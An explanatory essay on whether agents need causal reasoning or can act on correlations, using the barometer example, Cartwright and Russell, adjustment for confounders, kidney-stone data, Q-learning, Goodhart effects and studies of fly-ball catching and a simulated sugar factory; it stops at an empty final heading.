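# Does acting on the world require causal reasoning, or is correlation enough?

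## What is the difference between a correlation and a cause for someone who has to act?

Two things are correlated if learning about one changes the probability of the other. One thing causes another if changing the first, while leaving everything else alone, would also change the second. Philosophers and statisticians have argued for more than a century over how correlation and causation are connected. Psychologists and computer scientists have joined the debate because they study things that learn from experience and then act on it.

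The difference matters most to agents, meaning anything that selects actions to bring about an outcome, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a robot. Any lasting correlation can be used to forecast an outcome, but changing the outcome requires an action that it depends on, and correlations don't always show which actions those are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a passer-by who sees the lights on in a house and can infer that someone is home. If he lets himself in and switches the lights on, he can't infer that anyone else is there.

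### A barometer and a storm

The usual example in philosophy is a barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes from a 1969 work by Richard Jeffrey. A drop in air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and, a little later, brings on a storm, but the lower reading does not affect the weather.

Suppose pressure is low on 30% of days, storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, and the barometer reads pressure perfectly. A fisherman who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 0.8, written P(storm | low reading) = 0.8, where the bar means "given". If he hasn't looked at the barometer, the probability he should expect is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The reading and the storm are strongly correlated, because a low reading raises the probability of a storm from 0.31 to 0.8.

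Now he opens the case and pushes the needle down with his finger. This doesn't change the air pressure, which is still low on 30% of days, so the probability of a storm is still 31%. In his records, only 10% of high readings come before a storm. A fisherman who relied on that correlation would glue the needle to "fair" and expect to cut his risk from 31% to 10%, but storms would come as often as before.

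Pushing the needle is an *intervention*, which means it sets a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. (A variable is anything that can take different values, such as the pressure or the reading.) The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes an intervention as do(X = x). Here, P(storm | low reading) = 0.8, but P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.31. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that a value carries information about its causes and their other effects only if it arose in the normal way, rather than being forced.

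Woodward, in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, requires that an intervention on X affect Y only through X. Lowering the air pressure over a whole region would bring down a barometer's needle and bring on a storm, but it wouldn't count as an intervention on the needle, because the drop in pressure would cause the storm without involving the needle.

Pressure in this example is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes an action and an outcome correlate even if the action has no effect on the outcome. A *causal graph* of the example uses arrows to show which variables would change if someone set another. One arrow runs from pressure to reading and another from pressure to storm, but none runs between reading and storm. Forcing the needle removes the arrow from pressure to reading and leaves the other in place.

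A *causal model* is a causal graph together with its probabilities, which are enough to predict the result of any intervention on its variables. The barometer's model has three parts, which are how often pressure is low, how the reading depends on pressure, and how storms depend on pressure. Multiplying them gives the probability of any combination of pressure, reading and weather. To predict the effect of forcing the needle, we replace the part about the reading with the forced value and keep the other two. The probability of a storm is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, as before.

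The fisherman could not have got 0.31 from his records alone, without the graph. Suppose a magic barometer's reading controlled the air pressure, which in turn caused storms. If its needle dropped on 30% of days, the records would match the ordinary fisherman's exactly, but pushing the needle down would raise the chance of a storm to 0.8. Woodward makes the general point that a common cause and a chain can produce the same correlations and differ only in what happens under interventions.

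If the barometer is perfect, the records contain no day with high pressure and a low reading. Pushing the needle down on a fine morning creates such a day, so the records contain no storm frequency for it. The calculation uses 0.1 because the causal diagram has no arrow from the reading to the storm, and we leave that arrow out because we know how barometers work.

The barometer is still useful to him. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent may be in, and "stay in harbour when the reading is low, otherwise sail" is a good one. The reading is evidence about the weather, and staying in harbour causes the boat to avoid a rough sea. Under the right conditions, statistics alone can be enough to pick the best action. Pushing the needle up every morning is also a policy, but it is worthless because moving the needle doesn't change the weather.

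### Why Cartwright thought agents need causes, and Russell thought physics does not

In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1979) discussed a piece of junk mail from TIAA, an insurer for college teachers. The letter said that TIAA policyholders live longer on average than customers of ordinary insurers, but conceded that buying a policy wouldn't make her live longer. She compared this with a case from the French canal works in Central America, where spraying oil on swamps was a good way to stop malaria and burying contaminated blankets did nothing. Cartwright took it to be an objective fact which of these strategies work, whatever the canal builders believed, wanted or could afford.

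Nancy Cartwright distinguished laws of association, which describe how often things occur together, from causal laws, which describe what brings about what. Decision theorists commonly counted a strategy as effective if the goal was more probable given the strategy. By that measure, buying life insurance is an effective way to live longer if policyholders tend to live longer, even if the policy does nothing to prolong their lives. Evidential decision theory still judges an action by what it would indicate, while causal decision theory judges it by what it would bring about.

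An obvious fix is to compare like with like. Cartwright's example is smoking and exercise. In a made-up population with equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers, 80% of smokers exercise but only 20% of non-smokers do. Among people who exercise, 10% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get heart disease. Among people who don't, 40% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers do. Smokers do worse in both groups, yet overall only 16% of them get heart disease, compared with 25% of non-smokers, so smoking looks protective. The correction is to compare smokers with non-smokers within each exercise group, then weight each group by its share of the whole population. Half the population exercises, so the adjusted rates are 25% for smoking and 17.5% for not smoking, and smoking looks harmful again.

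She argued that one should hold fixed all the other causes of the outcome, and nothing else. Her example was graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the university as a whole rejected a larger share of women than of men. Within departments the gap mostly disappeared, because women tended to apply to the departments that reject most of their applicants. People accept this as a defence against the charge of discrimination, but they wouldn't if the gap had disappeared when applicants were sorted by how well they roller-skate, even if the arithmetic were identical. The difference is that applying to a crowded department causes rejection and, as far as anyone knows, roller-skating doesn't. So an agent who wants to use statistics to tell good strategies from bad must already know some causal facts to decide how to sort the data.

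One could object that irrelevant factors like skating don't change the true probabilities, and only appear to matter because of accidents in a limited sample. Cartwright replied that some misleading correlations pass every statistical test one would want to impose, and stay stable over time and across random samples. Anyone who calls these correlations false needs a reason, and she thought that reason would have to serve the same purpose as her appeal to causes.

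She was arguing against Bertrand Russell, though she agreed with half of his view. Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". He observed that the word "cause" never occurs in an advanced science such as gravitational astronomy. Astronomers can use equations to calculate the positions of the planets at any instant, earlier or later, from their positions at two other instants. In that sense the future determines the past as much as the past determines the future, and nothing in the equations identifies one event as the cause. He added that everyday causes never quite guarantee their effects. For example, a man might put a penny in a slot machine, and an earthquake might wreck it before his ticket comes out. To guarantee the ticket, the "cause" would have to include the whole environment, and a cause described that fully will probably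 never happen twice.

Cartwright accepted that nobody can derive causes from such laws. What she denied was that there are no other laws.

Russell did allow for rough regularities in daily life. Struck matches usually light, so he was willing to call the striking a cause in a weak sense. He accepted that night is then the cause of day. By the same standard the falling needle causes the storm, which is the mistake the fisherman needs to avoid. Russell's remark about the will is more useful: a volition "operates" if similar volitions, in rather similar circumstances, are usually followed by what they aim at. Fighting malaria with oil passes this test, and pushing needles to prevent storms does not. This partly answers Cartwright in advance. But past success is a safe guide only if no confounder lies behind both the volition and the result, and that condition is itself about causes.

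Eagle (2023), in *Causal Fictionalism*, defends much of Russell's picture. To fix what happens at one place by the laws of physics alone, one would have to specify a vast region of the past, including the absence of everything that might interfere, and no human being can control that. Mosquito nets do reduce malaria, but to derive this from the equations one must add the assumption that nothing unusual will interfere. Eagle explores treating causal models as useful fictions rather than giving them up. Other philosophers hold that causation is real but appears only above the level of fundamental physics, a view that PhilPapers' *Causal eliminativism* lists as "neo-Russellian". Jovanović and Lazarević (2025), in *How Causal Realism Survived Russell's Attack*, find that most philosophers of causation still take it to be a real feature of the world. The fisherman doesn't need to settle this dispute,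 because he acts at the scale of needles, boats and storms, and his 0.31 stays the same whichever view is right.

Cartwright herself raised a more practical objection thirty years later. In her lecture *How To Do Things With Causes* (Cartwright 2009), she kept her old conclusion but called her argument for it "no good", because it assumed that an agent changes one factor and nothing else. Real actions seldom change only one factor. For example, California reduced class sizes to improve reading, but it did so across the whole state in a short time and needed far more teachers and classrooms than were available. Poor teaching and poor buildings cancelled out the benefit of smaller classes.

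Conversely, a correlation with no direct cause behind it may still hold when someone acts on it, depending on how they act. Nancy Cartwright's husband, Stuart Hampshire, was retiring from Oxford and considering a post at Stanford. He told her that he would live longer if he bought TIAA insurance, and she thinks he was right, because he would get it by becoming a professor in California. Pilots also rely on such a correlation when they steer by keeping a needle centred on a dial. The needle doesn't turn the aircraft, but within the mechanism the only way to move it is through something that also turns the aircraft. By contrast, pushing a barometer's needle with a finger doesn't change the air pressure. An agent therefore has to correctly predict the effect of the act it will actually perform, including everything that comes with it.

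### Four things "require" can mean

All of this concerns the world, and very little of it concerns what goes on inside an agent. Oil on a swamp works whoever sprays it and whatever they think they are doing. So the claim that acting requires causes, or causal knowledge, or causal reasoning, can mean at least four things:

1. *Fact*: the action must really cause the outcome.
2. *Information*: the agent's behaviour must contain causal information, so that an observer could work out from it something about what causes what.
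3. *Representation*: the agent must have something inside it that stands for causal relations, and must use it in selecting actions.
4. *Reasoning*: the agent must reason about causes explicitly, for instance by supposing an action and following out its consequences.

An old-fashioned thermostat shows how different these readings are. Its metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that starts the heater. The thermostat satisfies the fact reading because running the heater warms the room.

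If having causal knowledge means carrying information about causes, a thermostat has a little. Its switch closes when the room is cold and opens when it is warm, and the room stays at 20 degrees. An observer who knew only that could infer that the machine the switch controls heats the room, but could infer little else about cause and effect. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, consider a heater that has been altered so that it cools. The thermostat still closes the switch whenever the room is cold, so the room gets colder. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the same point, that a thermostat holds the room's temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed.

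An agent can therefore have more or less causal information. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider agents that have far more of it than the thermostat and do well across a large range of changes to their environment. They prove, under certain assumptions, that such an agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, meaning that somebody who had the policy could reconstruct the model from it. The proof holds regardless of how the agent works internally. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) similarly uses "implicit world model" for knowledge that one can extract from a policy even if nobody built a separate model into the agent.

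The bend in the thermostat's strip follows the temperature, so one might say that it represents temperature, but nothing in the device represents what the heater does to the room. A newer thermostat might store an estimate of how many degrees the room gains per minute of heating, and use it to set when it starts warming the house before breakfast. That number represents a single causal relation. The device uses it, since changing the number changes when the heater starts, though the only calculation it does with the number is a division.

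The "uses it" clause is there because finding information inside an agent is weak evidence that the agent acts on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined language models that had to choose actions in a simple grid world. A model could contain information relevant to the task and still act badly. Editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive the model's choice would be did much less to redirect the model than editing the text of its reasoning.

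Neither thermostat reasons, but the householder does if she works out that putting a candle under the thermostat would switch off the heater and leave the room cold. As in the barometer example, she imagines forcing an instrument and works out what will and won't follow. Psychologists explain this ability by causal mental models, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as internal representations that let people predict the results of interventions they have never tried.

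Kenton and colleagues point out that if the engineers who designed the thermostat had known the heater would cool the room, they would probably have wired the device differently, so the thermostat *together with* the process that created it does adapt. The thermostat itself only carries out the result of the engineers' reasoning.

People can also reason about causes and still fail to change the outcome. Whoever buried the contaminated blankets presumably had a theory of how malaria spreads. They made a plan based on what they took to be the cause and carried it out, but the malaria continued as before.

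## When is a correlation good enough to act on?

Whoever buried the blankets on the canal had a theory about causes and still failed. Conversely, people and machines can pick the right action from statistics alone, without working out what causes what, under at least four conditions.

### When the action doesn't change the thing predicted

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. A person facing a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain before deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. Someone who sees clouds can decide whether to take an umbrella to work from the chance of rain alone, because carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather.

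Their formula separates the two problems. Let X be the action, Y the outcome (rain) and π(X, Y) the payoff. When the agent changes X a little, the payoff changes by

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X).

The first term is the direct benefit of the action at a given level of rain, so calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The second is the benefit from changing the rain, and it contains ∂Y/∂X, the effect of the action on the rain. For an umbrella, ∂Y/∂X is zero, so only the forecast matters. A rain dance has no benefit except through the rain, so the first term is zero and only the causal effect matters. If getting soaked is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella, it's worth taking one whenever the chance of rain is above 10%, whether the forecast comes from clouds, a barometer or an aching knee.

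Hip and knee replacements, a more serious example, benefit patients only if they live long enough to recover. Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of 98,090 patients of Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, who had one of these operations in 2010. About 4.2% died between one and twelve months afterwards. A statistical model ranked the patients by risk using only their earlier insurance claims, and more than 40% of those in the riskiest 1% died in that period. The researchers estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

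They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused some of them, in which case the decision to operate would have affected the outcome being predicted. They also considered whether the riskiest patients might benefit most from surgery, but found that these patients had not made noticeably more visits for joint pain or physical therapy.

This first condition still requires some causal knowledge. The agent must know the payoff in advance, including that umbrellas keep rain off and that new hips relieve pain, but doesn't need to know what causes rain or death. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar case of a small investor, who can tell from past share prices what a different purchase would have earned because one person's trades hardly move the market. A large pension fund can't do this so easily, since its own buying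 would have pushed the price up.

### When the agent has chosen at random

Suppose the fisherman can sail to an east bay or a west bay. If he goes east mostly on calm mornings, his log may show better catches there only because calm weather is good for fishing. If he tosses a coin each morning, the weather can't influence where he goes, and neither can the season or the price of fuel. No common cause of choice and catch is left, so

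P(y | a) = P(y | do(a)).

In words, outcome y follows action a in his log as often as it would if someone set the action to a. He can still be misled by chance over a few trips. More trips will fix that, but they would not have fixed the confounding in his old log.

A very simple learner can use such trials. It stores one number for each bay, starting at 0.5. After each trip it moves that bay's number a tenth of the way towards 1 if the catch was good, or towards 0 if it was poor. One good day in the east raises the east's number to 0.55, and a bad day after that lowers it to 0.495. If catches are good on 40% of days in the east and 60% in the west, the numbers eventually hover around 0.4 and 0.6. The learner can then go west on most days and choose the bay by coin toss on a few, in case it has the order wrong.

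*Q-learning*, a standard way of training machines by reward, extends this to actions that pay off later. It stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, which estimates the total future reward from taking a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. When an action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the program updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

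Here α sets how far one experience moves the stored value, γ makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new situation. Say a delivery robot has stored a value of 6 for turning left at a junction. It turns left, gets a reward of −1, and reaches a spot where its best action has a stored value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate for turning left is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. With α = 0.5, the stored value moves halfway from 6 to 8, to 7.

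The difference between two actions' values in the same situation estimates how much more reward one would cause than the other. This table therefore contains causal information, but only about how the robot's own actions affect reward. It isn't a causal graph. Nobody could work out from it why turning left is better, and the robot would have to learn new values if its owners changed what they reward.

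Once the robot mostly takes its best-rated action, it no longer chooses at random. This does no harm if its choices depend only on chance and the situation it records, because it compares actions within the same situation. It must also keep trying every action now and then, and the building must not change.

Many agents can't experiment like this. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) note in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that trials can be prohibitively expensive, and that nobody can force workers to switch jobs at random to find out which jobs help their careers. These agents have to use records of choices that somebody made for a reason rather than at random.

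### When the records include what drove the choices

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) compared treatments for kidney stones in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*. They counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture in the back, succeeded in 83%. It also cost about half as much, £1,861 against £3,500.

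Julious and Mullee (1994) returned to this study in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*. Simpson's paradox, the kind of reversal in Cartwright's smoking figures, appears here when the results are split between small and large stones.

| Treatment | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (open surgery) | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| B (puncture) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

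Treatment A did better on both small and large stones. It looks worse overall because stone size is a confounder. Doctors used A mainly for large stones, which are harder to treat by either method.

If the records include every confounder, the *adjustment formula* gives the effect of an action:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z).

This is the correction from Cartwright's smoking example, where z is the recorded confounder and the sum is over its values. Only 25% of A's patients had small stones, but of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. Using the overall mix gives 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833 for A and 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779 for B. Giving everyone A would therefore succeed about 83% of the time, and giving everyone B about 78%, almost exactly the reverse of the raw figures. A hospital might still choose B because it is cheaper, but it would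 be accepting a lower success rate.

The calculation is right only if nothing besides stone size affected both the doctors' choice of treatment and their patients' chances of success. If doctors also steered frail patients away from open surgery, and frail patients do worse under either treatment, part of open surgery's lead comes from having healthier patients. The calculation also requires that some patients with each stone size had each treatment. If nobody with small stones had had open surgery, there would be no success rate to use for that group.

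Papineau (2025) stresses in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* that researchers need to include the common causes, which is much easier than including every cause. A patient's diet might affect recovery, but the doctors can ignore it if it had nothing to do with the choice of treatment. Epidemiologists and social scientists tend to think that researchers can often account for the common causes by choosing variables carefully, while enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine trust only randomised trials.

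Adjusting for more variables can also create misleading correlations. Papineau imagines that anxiety and weight both raise blood pressure but have no connection with each other. Among people who all have the same high blood pressure, those who aren't anxious will tend to be heavier, because something else must have raised their blood pressure. An analyst who adjusted for blood pressure would find a correlation between anxiety and weight that doesn't exist in the population as a whole. So, as Cartwright argued about roller-skating, choosing what to adjust for takes some causal knowledge.

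In practice, adjustment has a mixed record. *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*, an online essay, cites a 1987 study by Fraker and Maynard that compared standard statistical estimates for government job programmes with randomised results. For one programme, none of the 12 estimates came reasonably close to the experimental result, while for another, 4 of 12 did.

With a hidden confounder, even infinite data may not settle the size of an effect, but analysts can often calculate upper and lower limits for it. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) offers a way to tell how much of the range between those limits more records could remove, and how much would require an experiment or measuring the confounder. An agent may not need to narrow the range. If the lowest possible success rate for one treatment is above the highest possible rate for another,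 it can choose the first without knowing either rate exactly.

### When only the order has to be right

Fernández-Loría and Provost base their argument on this difference between estimating an effect accurately and choosing the right action. Suppose a firm should send an offer whenever it would raise a customer's chance of buying by at least 1 percentage point, and for one customer it would raise that chance by 3 points. A model that estimates 10 points is off by 7 but still leads the firm to send the offer, as it should, while a model that estimates 0.5 points is off by only 2.5 but leads the firm to withhold it.

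For the same reason, a large confounded data set can lead to better decisions than a small experiment. The experiment's estimate is right on average but may vary so much that it often falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The confounded estimate is off by a consistent amount, which doesn't change the decision if the estimate stays on the correct side. This bias can even help if it exaggerates effects that are already large.

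They tested a more extreme version on data from Criteo, an advertising platform that had shown an ad to a random 85% of nearly 14 million users. One model estimated how much the ad raised each user's chance of buying. A second model, trained only on users who hadn't seen the ad, predicted who would buy without it. Choosing whom to show the ad using the second model's predictions worked at least as well as using the first model's estimates, at any given cost.

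In *The Amenability Framework*, Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) explain how a correlation can be enough to choose which customers should see an ad. Interest in a product makes people more likely to buy it and, up to a point, easier to persuade. A score that rises with interest, and depends on a customer's recorded features only through interest, will therefore rank customers correctly by how much an ad would sway them. The ranking fails among people who have already decided to buy, because an ad can't make them more likely to do so. The method therefore suits products that few people want, where even the most promising customers have perhaps a 10% chance of buying.

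Public programmes often use a similar shortcut and help the people at greatest risk. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) tested this shortcut on data from five randomised trials, which covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, liquorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small school classes in Tennessee. In most of the trials, people at higher risk did benefit more on average, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. The researchers then deliberately biased the data, for instance by deleting the treated people who had benefited most. Choosing people by the effects estimated from this biased data still often beat choosing them by risk.

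That result depended on accurate effect estimates, which Sharma and Wilder got by letting their model see part of the outcomes in advance. The information collected in most of the trials wasn't enough to predict who would benefit. This is consistent with the advertising result, since effect estimates, even biased ones, do well with rich data, while simple scores do well when effects are hard to estimate.

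A newer method, *Rank-Learner* (2026), directly learns to rank people by how much they would benefit, without estimating the size of each benefit. It still assumes no hidden confounders. Without that assumption, someone has to judge whether the bias is large enough to reverse the order, and the records alone can't show that. In the kidney-stone study, A looked 5 points worse than B, but 5 points better after adjusting for stone size, so the bias from confounding was about 10 points. If A had really been 15 points better, the same bias would have left it ahead, and a doctor who had never considered stone size would still have chosen correctly.

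### How much observation leaves open

In each of these four cases the agent has something besides a correlation, such as a coin or the knowledge that umbrellas don't affect the weather. The *causal hierarchy theorem* explains why it needs something more. Pearl sorts questions into three levels: what an observer would see, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. According to the theorem, for almost every causal model the answers at one level don't determine all the answers at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over causal models has zero probability of being an exception.

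*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that observed probabilities never determine the results of all interventions. Part of the proof resembles the example of the ordinary and magic barometers. For any model in which some variables affect others, one can build a second model in which a single hidden variable sets them all, with its probabilities chosen to produce the same records. In the second model, forcing one variable changes none of the others.

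The theorem allows us to work out particular effects from records and some causal knowledge, as in the kidney-stone calculation, but it rules out getting every effect from records alone.

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much causal information observational records can lack. One of its constructions amounts to a master switch, ten relays and ten lamps. The master is on half the time, and every relay copies it. Each lamp is on exactly when the master and all the relays wired to that lamp are on. An observer therefore sees either everything on or everything off, whatever the wiring. But there are 100 possible wires between relays and lamps, each present or absent, so 2¹⁰⁰ different circuits would produce identical records. If the wiring was chosen at random, an observer has no better than a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of predicting what every intervention would do, however long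 they watch.

If someone holds one relay off, the lamps wired to it stay dark while the others still light half the time, so ten experiments, one for each relay, reveal the whole circuit. With m relays and m lamps, the missing information is m² bits.

Emadi built this example as a worst case, and real records usually contain more clues. He also proved that knowing the causal graph closes the gap almost completely if every combination of values sometimes occurs and there are no hidden confounders, because the observer can then calculate the effects of interventions from the records. With hidden confounders, a gap can remain even if the observer knows the graph.

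### How a correlation breaks when someone uses it as a lever

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Causal Goodhart* is the version in which the measure and the goal are correlated but changing the measure doesn't change the goal.

*Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* gives the example that towns with more churches also tend to have more bars, because both depend on population. Suppose every small town has 2 churches and 4 bars, and every large town has 10 churches and 20 bars. Doubling the number of churches then predicts the number of bars exactly. Someone who wanted fewer bars and thought churches caused them might demolish 8 churches in each large town, expecting 16 bars to close, but all 20 would stay open. The prediction would also stop working, because every town would now have 2 churches, whether it had 4 bars or 20.

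Once people acted on the correlation, the number of churches was no longer a reliable indicator, just as a barometer no longer indicates air pressure when a fisherman moves its needle with his finger. Until then, a surveyor who only counted churches could have kept using the correlation.

The essay suggests that such failures are common because, in a large causal network, two things can be correlated in many indirect ways, but there are few direct routes by which changing one would change the other. Forty variables make 780 pairs, most of which may show some correlation, and the essay speculates, without a proof, that the number of useful causal links grows more slowly. How often this holds would depend on the field.

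### How a false causal belief can survive

The campaigner would at least discover the mistake. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) model when acting on a mistaken causal belief exposes the mistake. Their agent has beliefs about which causal model is true, picks the action that looks best, sees some of the results and updates its beliefs. It is in a *steady state* if its action is the best one given its beliefs and the results never change those beliefs.

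They retell a story about colonial India, in which a governor offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. In their version, the snake population can be 0, 1 or 2. Each unit costs the governor 2, and paying the bounty costs him 1. He expects the bounty to reduce the population from 1 to 0, for a total cost of 1 instead of 2. But the population rises to 2, and his cost is 5. His beliefs can't account for this result, so he has to revise them, and he withdraws the bounty.

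Their other case is an invented tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun always rises, as the tribe expects, but it would also rise if the ritual did nothing. The tribe could find out whether the ritual matters only by skipping it, and they believe a morning with the ritual is worth 9 and a morning without it is worth 0. So they never skip it, and they can hold the false belief forever. Their records can't correct the belief either, because they include no mornings without the ritual.

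When outcomes are partly random, an agent may never settle on one action. Suppose the fisherman is sure that one bay gives good catches on 75% of days and the other on 50%, but doesn't know which is which. Both actually give 50%. If he keeps going east, he gradually becomes convinced by his results that the west bay is better. He switches, and the same thing happens there. Halpern and colleagues show that an agent like this goes back and forth forever. In this case switching doesn't reduce his catch, since the bays are equally good.

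A learner that sometimes acted at random would eventually skip the dawn ritual and see the sun rise anyway. The tribe has good reason not to try this, because skipping the ritual even once would be a disaster if their belief were true. Halpern and colleagues also consider agents who suspect that their beliefs are incomplete and so put some value on being surprised. Such agents experiment mainly when their known options are poor, so a tribe that sees the sun rise every morning has little reason to experiment.

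## How do people do things well that they cannot explain?

The tribe with the dawn ritual can say why it performs the ritual, but its explanation is false. Skilled people, such as cyclists and bow-makers, often get the right result reliably but can't explain how, or give an explanation that doesn't match what they do. So acting well doesn't seem to require explicit reasoning about causes. It might still require causal information, or a representation of causes that the person can't put into words, and this may vary by skill.

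### Catching a ball without working out where it will land

A fielder who runs to catch a high fly ball probably doesn't calculate where it will come down. He would have to account for the ball's speed, direction and spin, as well as wind and air resistance, and people seem to be bad at this. Shaffer and McBeath reported in 2005 that even skilled baseball players couldn't predict where balls would land.

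Dienes and McLeod (1993), in *How to Catch a Cricket Ball*, showed that a much simpler rule works. Let α be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. Its tangent, tan α, is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. The rule is to run so that tan α rises at a steady rate, or in symbols

d²(tan α)/dt² = 0.

Suppose the ball starts off rising at 20 metres per second and moving across the field at 10 metres per second. If we ignore air resistance and the fielder's height, and round gravity to 10 m/s², it lands after 4 seconds, 40 metres away. Three fielders who stood still would see this:

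| Distance from the batter | tan α after 1 s | after 2 s | after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m (where the ball lands) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 50 m (too far back) | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 35 m (too close) | 0.60 | 1.33 | 3.00 |

For a fielder at 40 metres, tan α rises by the same amount every second. At 50 metres it rises more and more slowly, so he should run forward. At 35 metres it rises faster and faster, so he should run back.

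The rule also works while the fielder is running, provided he can run fast enough. His horizontal distance from the ball always equals the ball's height divided by tan α. If tan α has been rising steadily, it is positive when the ball comes down. The ball's height is then zero, so his distance from it is also zero. This argument doesn't depend on how the ball moves through the air, and Dienes and McLeod found that the rule generally works whatever the air resistance.

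Fielders seem to catch a ball by running so that the acceleration of tan α stays at zero, where α is the angle of elevation of their gaze to the ball. *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball* (McLeod and Dienes, 1996) reports this pattern in skilled fielders filmed running forwards and backwards to catch balls from a bowling machine 45 metres away. Following this rule doesn't let a fielder predict where or when the ball will land, but it takes him through the right place at the right moment. McLeod, Reed and Dienes add that fielders usually stop following it a few hundred milliseconds before the catch, when they start moving their hands towards the ball using a different strategy.

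McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, proposed another rule, partly because people are poor at judging acceleration. The fielder runs so that the ball appears to travel along a straight line, and so judges the shape of its path instead of its timing. The Los Angeles Times' *Outfielders Use Eyes, Not Head* (1995) reported this as the reason fielders keep running into walls.

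Players could catch a ball by following either rule or by mentally calculating where it will land, so watching successful catches doesn't easily show which method they use. Brown University (2010) describes an experiment in which twelve college baseball and softball players wore head-mounted displays and chased virtual balls. The researchers changed the balls' vertical motion in mid-flight in ways that real balls never move. The players responded as the steady-tangent rule predicts, and not as the straight-line rule or a calculated landing point would predict.

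A fielder probably knows more than this. A player who turns his back on a long hit and sprints before looking up again can't be following an angle he doesn't see, so he must have at least a rough idea of where the ball is going.

In the ordinary case, though, the fielder satisfies the fact reading of "require", because running does bring him to the ball. His behaviour also contains some causal information, that running back slows the rise of tan α and running forward speeds it up. He doesn't need to represent the forces on the ball. He is rather like the old thermostat, except that his rule works under a much wider range of conditions.

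### Running a sugar factory

Perhaps only fast bodily skills are like this. The psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent tested a slow one in 1984, when they asked people to run a simulated sugar factory. On each turn the participants chose a workforce of between 100 and 1,200, and the computer then showed them the factory's output, between 1,000 and 12,000 tons. They had to keep it near a target of 9,000. Nobody told them the formula, which was

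output = 2 × workforce − previous output + error,

with workers in hundreds, output in thousands of tons, and a random error of −1, 0 or 1.

The factory is hard to control. Suppose the last output was 6,000 tons and a manager decides that 900 workers must be right for a target of 9,000 tons. Leaving out the error, the next output in thousands of tons is 2 × 9 − 6 = 12. If she keeps 900 workers, the one after that is 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, and output continues to alternate between 12,000 and 6,000 tons. To hit the target, she has to choose a number of workers, in hundreds, about halfway between the last output and the target, in thousands of tons. That means 700 or 800 workers after an output of 6,000 tons, and 1,000 or 1,100 after an output of 12,000.

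Practice made people better at controlling the factory, but no better at answering questions about how it would respond. Hearing an explanation of the system helped people answer more questions correctly, but didn't improve their control. Berry and Broadbent found that instruction did improve control when participants also had to talk through their decisions as they worked.

A manager could control the factory without the formula by remembering what she did last time in a similar situation and whether it worked. In 1995, Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey found that people controlled the factory better in situations they had already met, which suggests they relied on remembered cases. Like the delivery robot's table of values, these memories contain causal information but don't show why a move works.

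David Shanks and Mark St John objected in 1994 to experiments like this one. They argued that before concluding that people can't report what they know, researchers must test the knowledge people are actually using. Someone who remembers forty good moves may be able to describe them but do badly on a question about the general relation between workers and output. The sugar factory is therefore good evidence that control doesn't require reasoning from a general causal rule, but weaker evidence that the knowledge is unconscious. It is also evidence that causal knowledge in words isn't enough, because the instructed managers had that knowledge and couldn't use it.

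### What the arm expects

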